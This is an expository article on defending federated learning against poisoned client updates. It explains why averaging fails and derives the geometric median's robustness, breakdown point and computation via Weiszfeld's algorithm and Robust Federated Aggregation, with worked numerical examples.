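# Robust aggregation in federated learning as a convex optimisation problem: the geometric median and related rules

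## How can one poisoned update take over an averaged model?

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant (a *client*) trains a copy on its own data, and the server merges the trained copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data, but much of it is too private to copy into a data centre.

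The server usually merges the clients' vectors by averaging them, and statisticians have long known that a single extreme value can move an average anywhere. Robust aggregation is the study of merging rules that lack this weakness. In many of these rules, the server chooses the merged vector that minimises an objective, a function that measures how badly a candidate fits the clients' vectors. The plain average also minimises an objective of this kind, and that objective explains why it fails.

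### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) splits each round of training into five steps. The server selects some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains on its local data and uploads an *update*. The server combines the updates into one vector, the *aggregate*, and uses it to change the shared model. An update may hold the client's new model parameters, the change in those parameters, or a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error on the client's data rises fastest. The choice makes little difference to the geometry, because every update is a list of numbers and therefore a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters.

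Phones and hospitals run this loop on very different scales. By Avent and colleagues' figures, a typical phone application selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone may take part once or never. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, its phone keyboard uses federated learning only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle. Sensor networks also have many small devices that join and drop out and have limited energy.

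Federations of organisations have perhaps 2 to 100 clients, and nearly all of them take part in every round. The Cancer AI Alliance, for example, joins four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, 2026). GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed breakthroughs* reports that models train behind each centre's firewall and only summaries of what they learned leave the centre.

The standard merging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In a round with n clients, client i sends an update x_i, and FedAvg computes the aggregate z = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, where the weight w_i is client i's share of the training examples. If all clients have the same amount of data, every weight is 1/n and z is the ordinary mean.

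How well averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, the broadcast at the start of each round gives every client the same starting parameters.

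Even honest clients send different updates, because their data differ. One person's photographs and messages do not represent everybody's, and some people use their phones far more than others. These differences are called *heterogeneity*. They spread the honest updates apart, and the variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the honest updates to their own mean. The server's goal is to recover that mean, the *honest average*. Heterogeneity makes this harder because an honest client with unusual data can look much like a dishonest one.

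Few deployed systems try to defend against poisoned updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the paper lists no security guarantee against poisoned updates for eleven of them.

### What an attacker may control

Suppose f of the n clients, a fraction δ = f/n, are *corrupted*. Corruption can be accidental, as when a broken sensor or a hardware bug produces a wrong update. For deliberate attacks, *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) describes a series of increasingly powerful attackers.

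The weakest attacker changes a client's training data once, before training begins, and the client then follows the procedure faithfully. The usual example is label flipping, in which the attacker marks pictures of one class as another. A somewhat stronger attacker rewrites the data in every round after looking at the current model, which the server broadcasts. A still stronger attacker uses *update poisoning*, skipping local training and uploading any vector it chooses. The strongest attacker also makes the client depart from the protocol by which the clients and the server jointly compute the aggregate. This matters when the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only sums of updates, because the clients then take part in the computation and can sabotage it.

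Pillutla and colleagues reserve the word *Byzantine* for the strongest level of corruption, but others use it more loosely. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues call a client Byzantine if it can upload any vector. In their setting, the server reads each update and computes the aggregate alone, so a client has no other way to interfere.

An attacker who can send any update can do everything that an attacker who only poisons data can, because poisoned data always produces some update. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates therefore withstands poisoned data as well. It is less clear whether choosing the update freely makes an attacker strictly more powerful. Avent and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that it does, but knew of no proof. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues cite more recent work that suggests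 equivalences between the two kinds of attack.

Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates from the current round. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the attacker to know those updates, because a client that waits to see them all has to wait for the slowest client and risks missing its own upload deadline. Assuming full knowledge is still useful in a proof, since a guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also holds against one who knows less.

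Corrupted clients may also *collude*. They can coordinate their uploads within a round, or pass on what they learned to clients that the server selects later. Collusion lets attackers use one poisoned update to make another more effective. One person may control all the corrupted clients, and in a Sybil attack that person invents the extra ones. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives Sybil attacks as a prominent case of collusion. Attacks can also work without collusion. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an effective attack by clients that never communicate, and a single corrupted client is enough against a plain average.

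### The average as a least-squares problem

Take equal weights, and let the server look for the point z with the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates:

F(z) = ‖z − x_1‖² + ‖z − x_2‖² + … + ‖z − x_n‖².

Here ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Let m be the mean of the updates, and split each difference as z − x_i = (z − m) + (m − x_i). Squaring gives a cross term for each client, and these cross terms add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains is

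F(z) = n‖z − m‖² + F(m).

The second part does not depend on z, and the first part is zero at z = m and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the only minimiser.

This is a *convex problem*, like most of the problems used in robust aggregation. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl but not a landscape with two valleys. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. When a convex function is minimised over a convex set, every local minimum is a global one, so the server cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The convexity applies only to the merging step, in which the updates are fixed and the server has to find a single vector z, and not to training the neural network, which is generally a non-convex problem.

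The objective also shows how strongly each client affects the aggregate. Halving F doesn't move its minimiser, and client i contributes the term x_i − z to the negative gradient of F/2. This term is the client's *pull*, which points from the aggregate towards the client's update. The pulls cancel at the minimiser. The strength of each pull equals the distance between the aggregate and the update, so an update twice as far away pulls twice as hard, with no upper limit.

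A small example makes this concrete. Four honest clients send the corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The honest average is (0.5, 0.5), and the variance of the honest updates is 0.5. A fifth client is corrupted and sends (M, 0.5) for some number M of its choosing. The mean of all five has second coordinate 0.5 and first coordinate

(0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + M)/5 = (2 + M)/5.

At M = 100 the aggregate's horizontal coordinate is 20.4, compared with 0.5 for the honest clients alone. The forces balance at that point. The corrupted update lies 79.6 to the right of the aggregate and pulls with strength 79.6. The honest updates pull left with strengths 20.4, 20.4, 19.4 and 19.4, which also add up to 79.6 (their small vertical pulls cancel). At M = 1,000 the aggregate moves out to 200.4, even though all four honest updates lie in the unit square.

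The attacker can also aim. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can make any linear rule with non-zero weights output any vector it likes. For the mean the recipe takes one line. To put the aggregate at a target t, the last client sends

x_n = n·t − (x_1 + … + x_{n−1}).

When the server averages n updates, a client that knows the sum of the other updates can make the average equal any vector t by sending n·t minus that sum. The honest updates cancel out, and dividing by n leaves exactly t. For example, if four honest updates add up to (2, 2), a fifth client that wants the average to be (−3, 7) sends 5·(−3, 7) − (2, 2) = (−17, 33). That client alone determines the next global model if the updates are model parameters, or the direction and length of the next training step if they are gradients.

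If h is the average of the other clients' updates, the recipe becomes x_n = h + n(t − h), so the attacker's update must be n times as far from h as the target t is. In a hospital-sized federation, such as the six-client one in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), that factor would be about six if the clients held equal amounts of data. In a training round with 5,000 phones, it would be 5,000. Weighting by data size changes the factor to 1/w for a client with weight w and changes nothing else. The attacker does not need to know h precisely. If it uses a guess, the aggregate misses the target by slightly less than the error in the guess, and a corrupted client can get a fair guess by first training honestly on its own data.

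Statisticians measure this fragility by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far away. It is 1/n for the mean of n inputs (*Robustness of deepest projection regression functional*, 2018) and about one half for the median of a list of numbers. No rule can do better than one half, because the server cannot tell honest clients from corrupted ones when half of them are corrupted.

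Random client selection gives limited protection here, because taking over a mean requires only one corrupted client in one round. In a setting considered by Chen and colleagues, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, so a single corrupted client takes part in one round out of ten on average. Random selection is a serious obstacle to attacks that need many corrupted clients or repeated participation. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The chance that a particular client is picked in five given consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000. Several attacks that look strong in idealised tests lost their effect in Chen and colleagues' more realistic ones.

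### Why not throw out the bad update?

If the server can see individual updates, it can easily spot the corrupted one at M = 100. This is harder at M = 3, where the mean has first coordinate 1 and so lies on the edge of the honest square. The server then has to decide whether the fifth client is corrupted or merely has unusual data. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel a corrupted client's effect by setting its weight to zero, but only if it knows which client is corrupted.

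They also considered having the server pick one of the updates it received instead of averaging them. The server would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against a lone attacker at (100, 0.5). The sum is about 9,800 for a corner of the square and about 39,600 for the attacker's point, so the server picks a corner.

A sixth client can collude with the fifth by sending (20.4, 0.5), which is the mean of the other five updates and therefore also the mean of all six. The mean has the smallest sum of squared distances of any point, so the server is certain to pick the sixth client's update. That update scores about 7,900, while the best honest update scores about 10,200. The fifth client's update is not chosen, but it moves the mean far from the honest updates, to the point the sixth client sends. Two colluding clients can therefore defeat a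 rule that withstood one attacker acting alone.

Both failures come from squaring the distances, which makes an update's pull proportional to its distance. A remote update therefore decides where the centre is, whether the server outputs that centre or the update nearest to it. When every client is honest, though, minimising the sum of squared distances gives exactly the average the server wants. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe the choice of objective as a trade-off between that accuracy and robustness under attack. Minimising the sum of plain distances instead gives the geometric median, and other objectives lie in between. To choose among them, a designer must ask which ones limit an update's pull however far away it lies, and how much of the mean's accuracy the server loses by using them.

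## Why does minimising a sum of distances limit each client's pull?

The plain average minimises a sum of squared distances, and the squares let a remote update pull without limit. Leaving them out gives a different centre. For updates x_1, …, x_n with positive weights w_1, …, w_n that sum to one, the *weighted geometric median* is the point z that minimises

g(z) = w_1‖z − x_1‖ + w_2‖z − x_2‖ + … + w_n‖z − x_n‖.

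With equal weights, the minimiser is the plain geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. If the updates are single numbers, it is the ordinary median. Moving a candidate point z slightly to the right brings it closer to every update on its right and farther from every update on its left by the same amount, so the total stops falling once there are as many updates on one side as on the other.

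The problem is much older than machine learning. Pierre de Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points, and Evangelista Torricelli found it. Alfred Weber's 1909 book on the location of industry made the weighted version famous as the problem of where to put a facility to minimise transport costs.

### A convex problem, almost always with one answer

The triangle inequality is enough to show that g is convex. For any two candidates a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

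‖λa + (1 − λ)b − x_i‖ = ‖λ(a − x_i) + (1 − λ)(b − x_i)‖ ≤ λ‖a − x_i‖ + (1 − λ)‖b − x_i‖.

The distance to a single update therefore never rises above the straight line between its values at a and b, and a sum of such functions with positive weights has the same property. A minimiser always exists because g is continuous and grows without limit as z moves away from the updates.

Suppose that two different points a and b both minimise g. Their midpoint cannot give a smaller value of g, so the inequality must hold with equality for every client. That happens only if a − x_i and b − x_i point the same way or one of them is zero, and in either case x_i lies on the line through a and b. The geometric median is therefore unique unless all the updates lie on one line. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, reach the same condition by computing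 the curvature of the objective. When an even number of equally weighted updates lie on one line, every point between the two middle updates minimises g. Updates with millions of coordinates will practically never all lie on one line.

### Every client pulls with the same force

The gradient of a length ‖v‖ is v/‖v‖, a vector of length one. Client i's pull on the aggregate is therefore w_i u_i, where

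u_i = (x_i − z)/‖x_i − z‖

is the unit vector pointing from the aggregate to the update. Distance has dropped out of the strength and affects only the direction. At the minimiser the pulls cancel:

w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + … + w_nu_n = 0.

With equal weights we can multiply through by n, and then every client pulls with force one.

The formula for u_i is undefined when the aggregate sits exactly on client i's update, because the distance to that update has a sharp tip there. The distance rises with slope one in every direction from the tip, so the client can hold the aggregate in place against any combined pull up to its own weight. In the balance condition, u_i may then be any vector of length at most one. Since g is convex, any point that satisfies the balance condition is a global minimiser. An update is therefore a geometric median exactly when the combined pull of the other clients is no greater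 than the weight of the client that sent it.

The Varignon frame, a mechanical device named after the mathematician Pierre Varignon, solves the problem physically in two dimensions. It is a horizontal board with a hole at the position of each update. A string runs through each hole, and the upper ends are tied together in a knot. A weight proportional to w_i hangs from the string in hole i. Without friction, the weights sink until g, the sum of the string lengths on top of the board weighted by w_i, is as small as possible. The knot then rests at the weighted geometric median. A weight pulls on the knot with the same force whether its hole is a centimetre or a metre away. The corresponding device for the mean would use springs instead of weights, and a spring pulls harder the further it stretches.

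If a client moves its update directly away from the aggregate, its pull on the aggregate stays the same. Moving the update sideways changes the direction of the pull, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that this effect is inversely proportional to the update's distance from the aggregate. They describe the rule as a voting principle, "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

The same limit applies to honest clients. If four clients send 0 and a fifth sends 10, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. This helps if the fifth client is corrupted, but if it is honest and has unusual data, the server loses its contribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this loss is bounded, because the mean and the geometric median of the same updates are never further apart than the square root of the updates' variance. In this example, the bound is 4 and the actual distance is 2.

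Rearranging the balance equation shows what happens to a remote update. If z is not itself one of the updates and d_i is the distance from z to x_i, then

z = (w_1x_1/d_1 + … + w_nx_n/d_n) / (w_1/d_1 + … + w_n/d_n).

The geometric median is thus a weighted average in which each client's weight is divided by the distance from its update to the median, z. It always lies in the convex hull of the updates, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The distances on the right-hand side depend on z, so Weiszfeld's algorithm, the usual numerical method, starts from a guess and repeats the calculation.

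A server could instead take the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. That point also minimises a sum of distances, but measured along the coordinate axes, and it can lie outside the convex hull of the updates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three clients that send (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which lies outside their triangle, while the geometric median is the triangle's centre. Rotating the axes can also change the coordinate-wise median, but not the geometric median. The geometric median does depend on how each axis is scaled relative to the others, so a network layer with unusually large numbers will count for more in the distances.

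### The four corners again

Return to the four honest clients at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and let f corrupted clients all send (M, 0.5) with M large. The arrangement is symmetric about the horizontal line at height 0.5, so the aggregate is some point (x, 0.5), and the vertical pulls cancel in pairs. The corrupted clients pull to the right with a total force of f. Each of the two left-hand corners is √(x² + ¼) away and pulls left with force x/√(x² + ¼). The right-hand corners contribute in the same way with x − 1 in place of x. The forces balance when

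2x/√(x² + ¼) + 2(x − 1)/√((x − 1)² + ¼) = f.

M does not appear in this equation. With one attacker, the solution is x ≈ 0.812. The left-hand corners then pull the aggregate left with a combined force of 1.703, which balances the combined force of 0.703 from the right-hand corners, still to its right, plus the attacker's force of 1. Two attackers move the aggregate to 1.049 and three move it to 1.341, however far beyond those points they place their updates.

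The weighted-average formula gives the same result. With one attacker at M = 100, the attacker has about 0.17% of the weight, so its update adds about 0.17 to the first coordinate. At M = 1,000, it has about 0.017% of the weight and again adds about 0.17.

With a fourth attacker, the corrupted clients pull right with a combined force of 4. The four honest clients could match this only if they all pulled exactly left, but at any finite distance their pulls are slightly slanted. Their combined leftward force is below 4 everywhere, so the aggregate moves right until it reaches M.

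| Corrupted clients at (100, 0.5) | First coordinate of the mean | First coordinate of the geometric median | Median's distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 0.812 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 1.049 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 43.1 | 1.341 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 100 | 99.5 |

With four attackers the geometric median ends up further out than the mean, which still gives the honest clients half the weight.

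### What colluding clients can reach

The corrupted updates in the example were all at the same point, but colluders can also send different updates. Suppose all n clients have equal weight, f of them collude, and the other h = n − f are honest. Let G(z) be the sum of the honest clients' unit pulls at a point z. The *reachable set*, which contains every aggregate the colluders can produce, consists of the points z where G(z) has length at most f.

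The colluders cannot move the aggregate beyond this limit, because their pulls must cancel G(z) at the aggregate, and f vectors of length at most one have a sum of length at most f. They can reach every point within the limit by all sending z itself. Each colluder can then supply any force up to one, so together they can balance G(z) if its length is at most f. If z coincides with an honest update, that client can also supply any force up to one, so it is enough that some permitted value of G(z) has length at most f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for a single strategic client, and the argument for f colluders is the same.

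To move a mean to its target, a lone attacker has to send a value n times as far from the honest clients' mean as the target is. With the geometric median, colluders can move the aggregate to any reachable point by sending that point, so a filter that looks for extreme values may not detect them. In the four-corner example, an attacker that sends (0.7, 0.5) moves the aggregate to exactly that point. If the target lies outside the reachable set, sending it does not always bring the aggregate as close to it as possible, which gives clients a reason to misreport.

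The reachable set can extend further in some directions than in others. A single attacker far out along the diagonal, at (M, M), moves the aggregate to about (0.789, 0.789), which is 0.41 from the honest average. An attacker far out along the horizontal moves it only 0.31. Two attackers at (M, M) move the aggregate exactly to the honest corner (1,1), and a third there moves it no further, because the honest client at that corner holds it there.

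Disagreement among honest clients can stretch the attacker's reachable set much more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place many honest clients in equal groups at the corners of a long, thin rectangle, (±X, ±1). A lone attacker's reachable set is then approximately an ellipse, longest in the direction in which the honest clients disagree most. By their calculation of the curvature, it is about X² times as long as it is wide, or 64 times when X = 8.

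### Why the rule breaks down at one half

Suppose all honest updates lie within a distance r of some point c, and consider a candidate z at a distance D from c, with D greater than r. From z, the ball that contains the honest updates fills a cone whose half-angle has sine r/D. Every honest pull points into that cone, so its component towards c is at least √(1 − r²/D²). The h honest clients together pull towards c with a force of at least h√(1 − r²/D²), and z is reachable only if this is no more than f. Solving for D gives

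D ≤ r · h/√(h² − f²) whenever f < h.

As long as the honest clients are in the majority, the colluders cannot move the aggregate beyond this radius, whatever they send. If f ≥ h, however, the length of G(z) never exceeds h, and so never exceeds f, which means the colluders can move the aggregate to any point. The breakdown point is therefore one half, the highest value any such rule can have. The argument holds in any number of dimensions.

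The result goes back to Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*. They put the number of corrupted clients needed to break the geometric median of n updates at exactly n/2, rounded up. Shin and Oh (2025), in *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces*, found that the proof overlooks the possibility of ties. For example, if one honest client is at 0 and one corrupted client is at M on a line, every point between them is a geometric median. A server that breaks ties by choosing the minimiser closest to the origin returns 0 for every M, so the rule does not break down even though half the clients are corrupted. The original figure is right if every line contains fewer than n/2 (rounded down) of the updates, so the gap matters little in practice for large models.

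Robustness weakens well before half the clients are corrupted. Suppose the attackers in the four-corner example could pull with fractional force. A force of 3 moves the aggregate 0.84 from the honest average, a force of 3.9 moves it 2.3, and a force of 3.99 moves it 7.1. Statisticians call the point where a set of updates balances a constant outside force a *spatial quantile*. Shin and Oh prove that this point moves to infinity as the outside force approaches the combined strength of the updates, unless the updates all lie on a line in the direction of the force. Konen and Paindaveine (2026) study the breakdown points of these quantiles in *On the robustness of spatial quantiles*.

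### How loose are the usual bounds?

Papers on federated learning usually quote a simpler bound, which also covers unequal weights. Let θ be the total weight of the corrupted clients, c any reference point such as the honest average, and r the largest distance from c to an honest update. If θ is below one half, then

‖z − c‖ ≤ 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) · r.

The proof compares the objective at z with the objective at c. Write D for the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, each honest update is at least D − ‖c − x_i‖ from z, and each corrupted update is at least ‖c − x_i‖ − D from z. Multiply by the weights, add everything up, and use the fact that g(z) is no larger than g(c). The distances to the corrupted updates cancel, which leaves

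(1 − 2θ)D ≤ 2 × (the weighted sum of the honest distances to c).

The honest weights add up to 1 − θ and no honest distance exceeds r, so the bound follows. Stopping one line earlier gives a bound that uses the average honest distance instead of the largest. This version is useful when one honest client is far from the rest.

For one attacker in the four-corner example, θ is 0.2 and every honest update is 0.707 from the centre, so the bound allows a displacement of up to 1.89. The attacker at (M, 0.5) moves the geometric median by 0.31. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2015) shows that the simple bound holds for any norm, and that for the Euclidean norm the factor improves to (1 − θ)/√(1 − 2θ). With equal weights, this is the cone bound derived above.

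| Corrupted clients at (M, 0.5) | Corrupted weight θ | Displacement | Euclidean bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 5.66 |

Both bounds grow without limit as θ approaches one half, but the simple one grows much faster. It remains popular because it is easy to extend to an approximate minimiser. Pillutla and colleagues use a version in which the server stops at a point whose objective value is within ε of the minimum, which adds ε/(1 − 2θ) to the bound.

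Every version of the bound scales with r, the spread of the honest updates. A corrupted minority could not move the geometric median if all honest clients sent the same update, but when their data differ widely, even the sharper bound permits a large error.

### From combining estimates to combining clients

Minsker's paper, which circulated from 2013, is about getting a reliable estimate from data with occasional extreme values, not about attackers. The method is to split the data into groups, compute an estimate from each group, and take the geometric median of the estimates. Suppose there are 20 independent estimates, each with at most a 10% chance of missing the truth by more than some margin. By Minsker's theorem, their geometric median has at most a 0.3% chance of missing by more than 1.3 times that margin, because it can miss by that much only if many of the estimates are bad at once.

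In one simulation, Minsker fitted a regression with 1,000 coefficients to 300 observations, each of which had a 1-in-500 chance of carrying an enormous error. A standard method had a relative error above 0.15 in 18 of 50 runs. Splitting the data into four groups and taking the geometric median of the four fits kept the error at or below 0.055 in every run. Minsker also compared the guarantees for the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median when estimating a mean. The coordinate-wise guarantee is better in low dimensions, but the geometric median's becomes better at 165 dimensions if the acceptable chance of failure is 10%, and at 15,806 if it is 1%. Many neural networks have far more parameters than that.

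The geometric median extends easily to distributed learning, where each machine's result is an estimate and some machines may be faulty. *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) used it to combine these estimates. Chen, Su and Xu applied it to every round of training in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), with federated learning as their main example. They allowed for Byzantine machines that know the whole system and collude.

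Their server sorts the machines into k batches, averages the gradients within each batch, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. A single batch gives the plain mean, and one batch per machine gives the geometric median of all the gradients. Averaging within a batch reduces the honest machines' random errors, but a corrupted machine spoils its whole batch, so the choice of k is a trade-off. If 5 of 100 machines are corrupted and the server uses 20 batches of five, up to a quarter of the batches may be bad, which raises Minsker's Euclidean factor from 1.00 to 1.06. If the honest errors are independent, averaging five of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of 2.2, so batching helps here. With 10 corrupted machines, half of the 20 batches could be bad, and the geometric median could then be arbitrarily far from the honest gradients.

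Chen, Su and Xu require k to exceed twice the number of corrupted machines by at least a small fixed proportion, and allow any larger k up to one batch per machine. They assume that the server knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted machines, and that every machine holds the same amount of data, drawn from the same source. Data on a population of phones is far from uniform in this way. Differences between clients weaken the case for batches in particular, because averaging a few clients removes less of this variation if clients in the same batch tend to resemble one another.

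### What happens if clients overstate their data?

Pillutla and colleagues weight each client in the geometric median by the size of its dataset, as Federated Averaging does. Whether the rule stays robust then depends on the corrupted share of the total weight, regardless of how many clients hold it. The threshold is one half, and *Wasserstein medians* (2023) proves the same threshold for medians of probability distributions.

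This creates a problem if clients report their own example counts. Suppose each of the four honest corner clients has 600 examples. An attacker at (M, 0.5) that truthfully reports 600 moves the aggregate to 0.812. If it claims 1,200, it pulls as hard as two clients and moves the aggregate to 1.049. If it claims 1,800, it moves the aggregate to 1.341. If it claims 2,400, it has half the total weight and can put the aggregate anywhere, as any single client can with a plain average.

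The server cannot inspect the counts and reject implausible ones, because the secure-averaging protocol that Pillutla and colleagues build on hides each client's weight and update from both the server and the other clients. The protocol would need a separate check on the weights, such as a proof that each one lies within an agreed range.

Unequal weights can let one client determine the aggregate even if every client is honest. Suppose hospitals are weighted by their number of records, and one hospital in a federation of six holds 55% of them. The other five pull with a combined force of at most 0.45, which is not enough to move the aggregate away from the large hospital's update. The weighted geometric median therefore equals that update, and the other five have no effect on the result. A weighted mean would have given their updates 45% of the weight.

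Equal weights remove both problems but give a phone with ten photographs the same pull as one with ten thousand, so the aggregate may represent the data badly even if it represents the clients well. They also don't prevent Sybil attacks, because two fake clients at the same point pull exactly as hard as one client with twice the weight. A server that uses equal weights therefore has to control who can join.

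## How is the geometric median computed when the server may see only sums?

The geometric median is a weighted mean whose weights depend on the median itself, so the server can't compute it in one step as it would an ordinary mean. It has to start from a guess and improve it, usually with the method Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. The server can run this method alone if it can read every update, but under secure aggregation it sees only sums, so the clients have to do part of the computation.

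### Weiszfeld's algorithm

Each pass of the algorithm has two steps. First, measure the distance from the current guess z to every update and give client i the weight β_i = w_i/‖z − x_i‖. Then replace z with the weighted average

(β_1x_1 + … + β_nx_n) / (β_1 + … + β_n).

Take the four honest clients at the corners of the unit square and one attacker at (100, 0.5), and start from the mean, (20.4, 0.5). All clients have equal weights, so w_i can be set to 1. The two left-hand corners are 20.41 away and get weight 0.0490 each, the two right-hand corners are 19.41 away and get 0.0515 each, and the attacker is 79.6 away and gets 0.0126. The new first coordinate is

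(2 × 0.0515 × 1 + 0.0126 × 100) / (2 × 0.0490 + 2 × 0.0515 + 0.0126) ≈ 6.36.

From (6.36, 0.5), the distances are 6.38, 5.39 and 93.6, and the weights become 0.157, 0.186 and 0.0107. The second pass gives

(2 × 0.186 × 1 + 0.0107 × 100) / (2 × 0.157 + 2 × 0.186 + 0.0107) ≈ 2.07.

| Passes | First coordinate | Attacker's share of the weight | Total distance to the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 20.4 | 20% | 159.2 |
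| 1 | 6.36 | 5.9% | 117.2 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 1.5% | 104.6 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.39% | 102.3 |
| Geometric median | 0.812 | 0.17% | 102.2 |

While the guess is far from the square, all four corners have nearly the same weight, and each pass cuts the distance to roughly a quarter. Close to the median, each pass removes about two thirds of the remaining error.

Stopping early can leave a large error that the table does not show. With the attacker at M = 1,000, three passes from the mean end at 4.40 instead of 1.03, and at M = 1,000,000 they end near 3,900. The exact geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, but a fixed number of passes from the mean leaves an error that grows in proportion to M. The server can avoid this by starting from a point that the attacker cannot move. From (0.5, 0.5), for example, one pass gives about 0.68 whether the attacker is at 100 or at 1,000, because the attacker's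 weight shrinks as fast as its distance grows.

### What happens when the guess lands on an update?

The weight 1/‖z − x_i‖ is infinite when z equals x_i. By convention, the algorithm usually stops there, although x_i may not be the geometric median. Suppose the server starts at (0,0), which is also the update of one honest client. The unit vectors from (0,0) towards the other four clients' updates sum to a vector of length 3.2. That length would have to be at most 1 for (0,0) to be the geometric median, so the algorithm stays at the wrong point.

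Harold Kuhn showed in 1973 that Weiszfeld's algorithm converges to the geometric median as long as no guess coincides with an update. But if a guess falls very close to an update, the algorithm divides by a tiny number, which is numerically unstable. Amir Beck and Shoham Sabach later found a starting point that guarantees a rate of convergence, but as Pillutla and colleagues point out, computing it requires the distance between every pair of updates. A server that sees only sums has no obvious way to get those distances.

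Pillutla and colleagues therefore change the objective slightly in their method, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA). They replace each distance ‖v‖ with a smoothed version that depends on a small number ν:

‖v‖_ν = ‖v‖²/(2ν) + ν/2 if ‖v‖ ≤ ν, and ‖v‖ otherwise.

The smoothing turns the sharp tip at each update into a small rounded bowl, as a Huber loss does, and changes each distance by at most ν/2. If the geometric median is at least ν from every update, the smoothed problem has exactly the same solution.

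To minimise the smoothed objective, they add an auxiliary number η_i for each client and minimise

G(z, η) = ½ Σ w_i (‖z − x_i‖²/η_i + η_i), with every η_i ≥ ν.

For a fixed z, the term in brackets is smallest when η_i equals the distance ‖z − x_i‖, and half the term then equals that distance. If the distance is below ν, the smallest permitted value, η_i = ν, is best and gives the smoothed distance. Minimising G over both z and η therefore solves the smoothed problem.

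G is also jointly convex in z and η. For a vector v and a positive number η, the ratio ‖v‖²/η is the maximum of 2u·v − η‖u‖² over all vectors u. For each fixed u, this expression is linear in v and η together, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

RFA alternates between the two sets of variables, and each step has a closed form:

1. With z fixed, set η_i = max(ν, ‖z − x_i‖).
2. With η fixed, G is a weighted sum of squared distances, so the best z is the weighted average of the updates with weights β_i = w_i/η_i = w_i/max(ν, ‖z − x_i‖).

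Neither step can increase G. Together they are Weiszfeld's algorithm with a lower limit on the distances, which programmers had already been using to avoid dividing by zero. The rule is still used on servers that see every update. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025), which deals with clients with mislabelled data, starts from the mean and applies the same limit, treating each model parameter separately.

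Smoothing guarantees that the algorithm eventually leaves a bad corner, but this can be slow. With ν = 10⁻⁶, the value Pillutla and colleagues use, an aggregate that starts at (0,0) in the example multiplies its distance from the corner by 3.2 per pass. It has moved only 0.00003 after three passes and needs about a dozen to move well away from the corner.

### How many passes does it take?

Pillutla and colleagues prove that after t passes from a starting point z_0 inside the updates' convex hull, the objective g exceeds its minimum by at most

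2‖z_0 − z*‖²/(ν̄t) + ν/2,

where z* is the geometric median and ν̄ is the smallest value that any η_i has taken so far. The floor guarantees that ν̄ is at least ν. To get within ε of the minimum, the server sets ν in proportion to ε and needs on the order of 1/ε² passes in the worst case. If the geometric median is not too close to any update, the ν/2 term disappears and about 1/ε passes are enough.

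The bound is very loose. After three passes in the four-corner example, it guarantees only that the average distance to the updates is within 217 of its minimum, while the Actual gap is 0.02. In tests on updates from real training runs, Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes gave a good solution. The error shrank by a roughly constant factor per pass, whereas the convergence of mirror-prox, a general-purpose method for convex problems, slowed over time.

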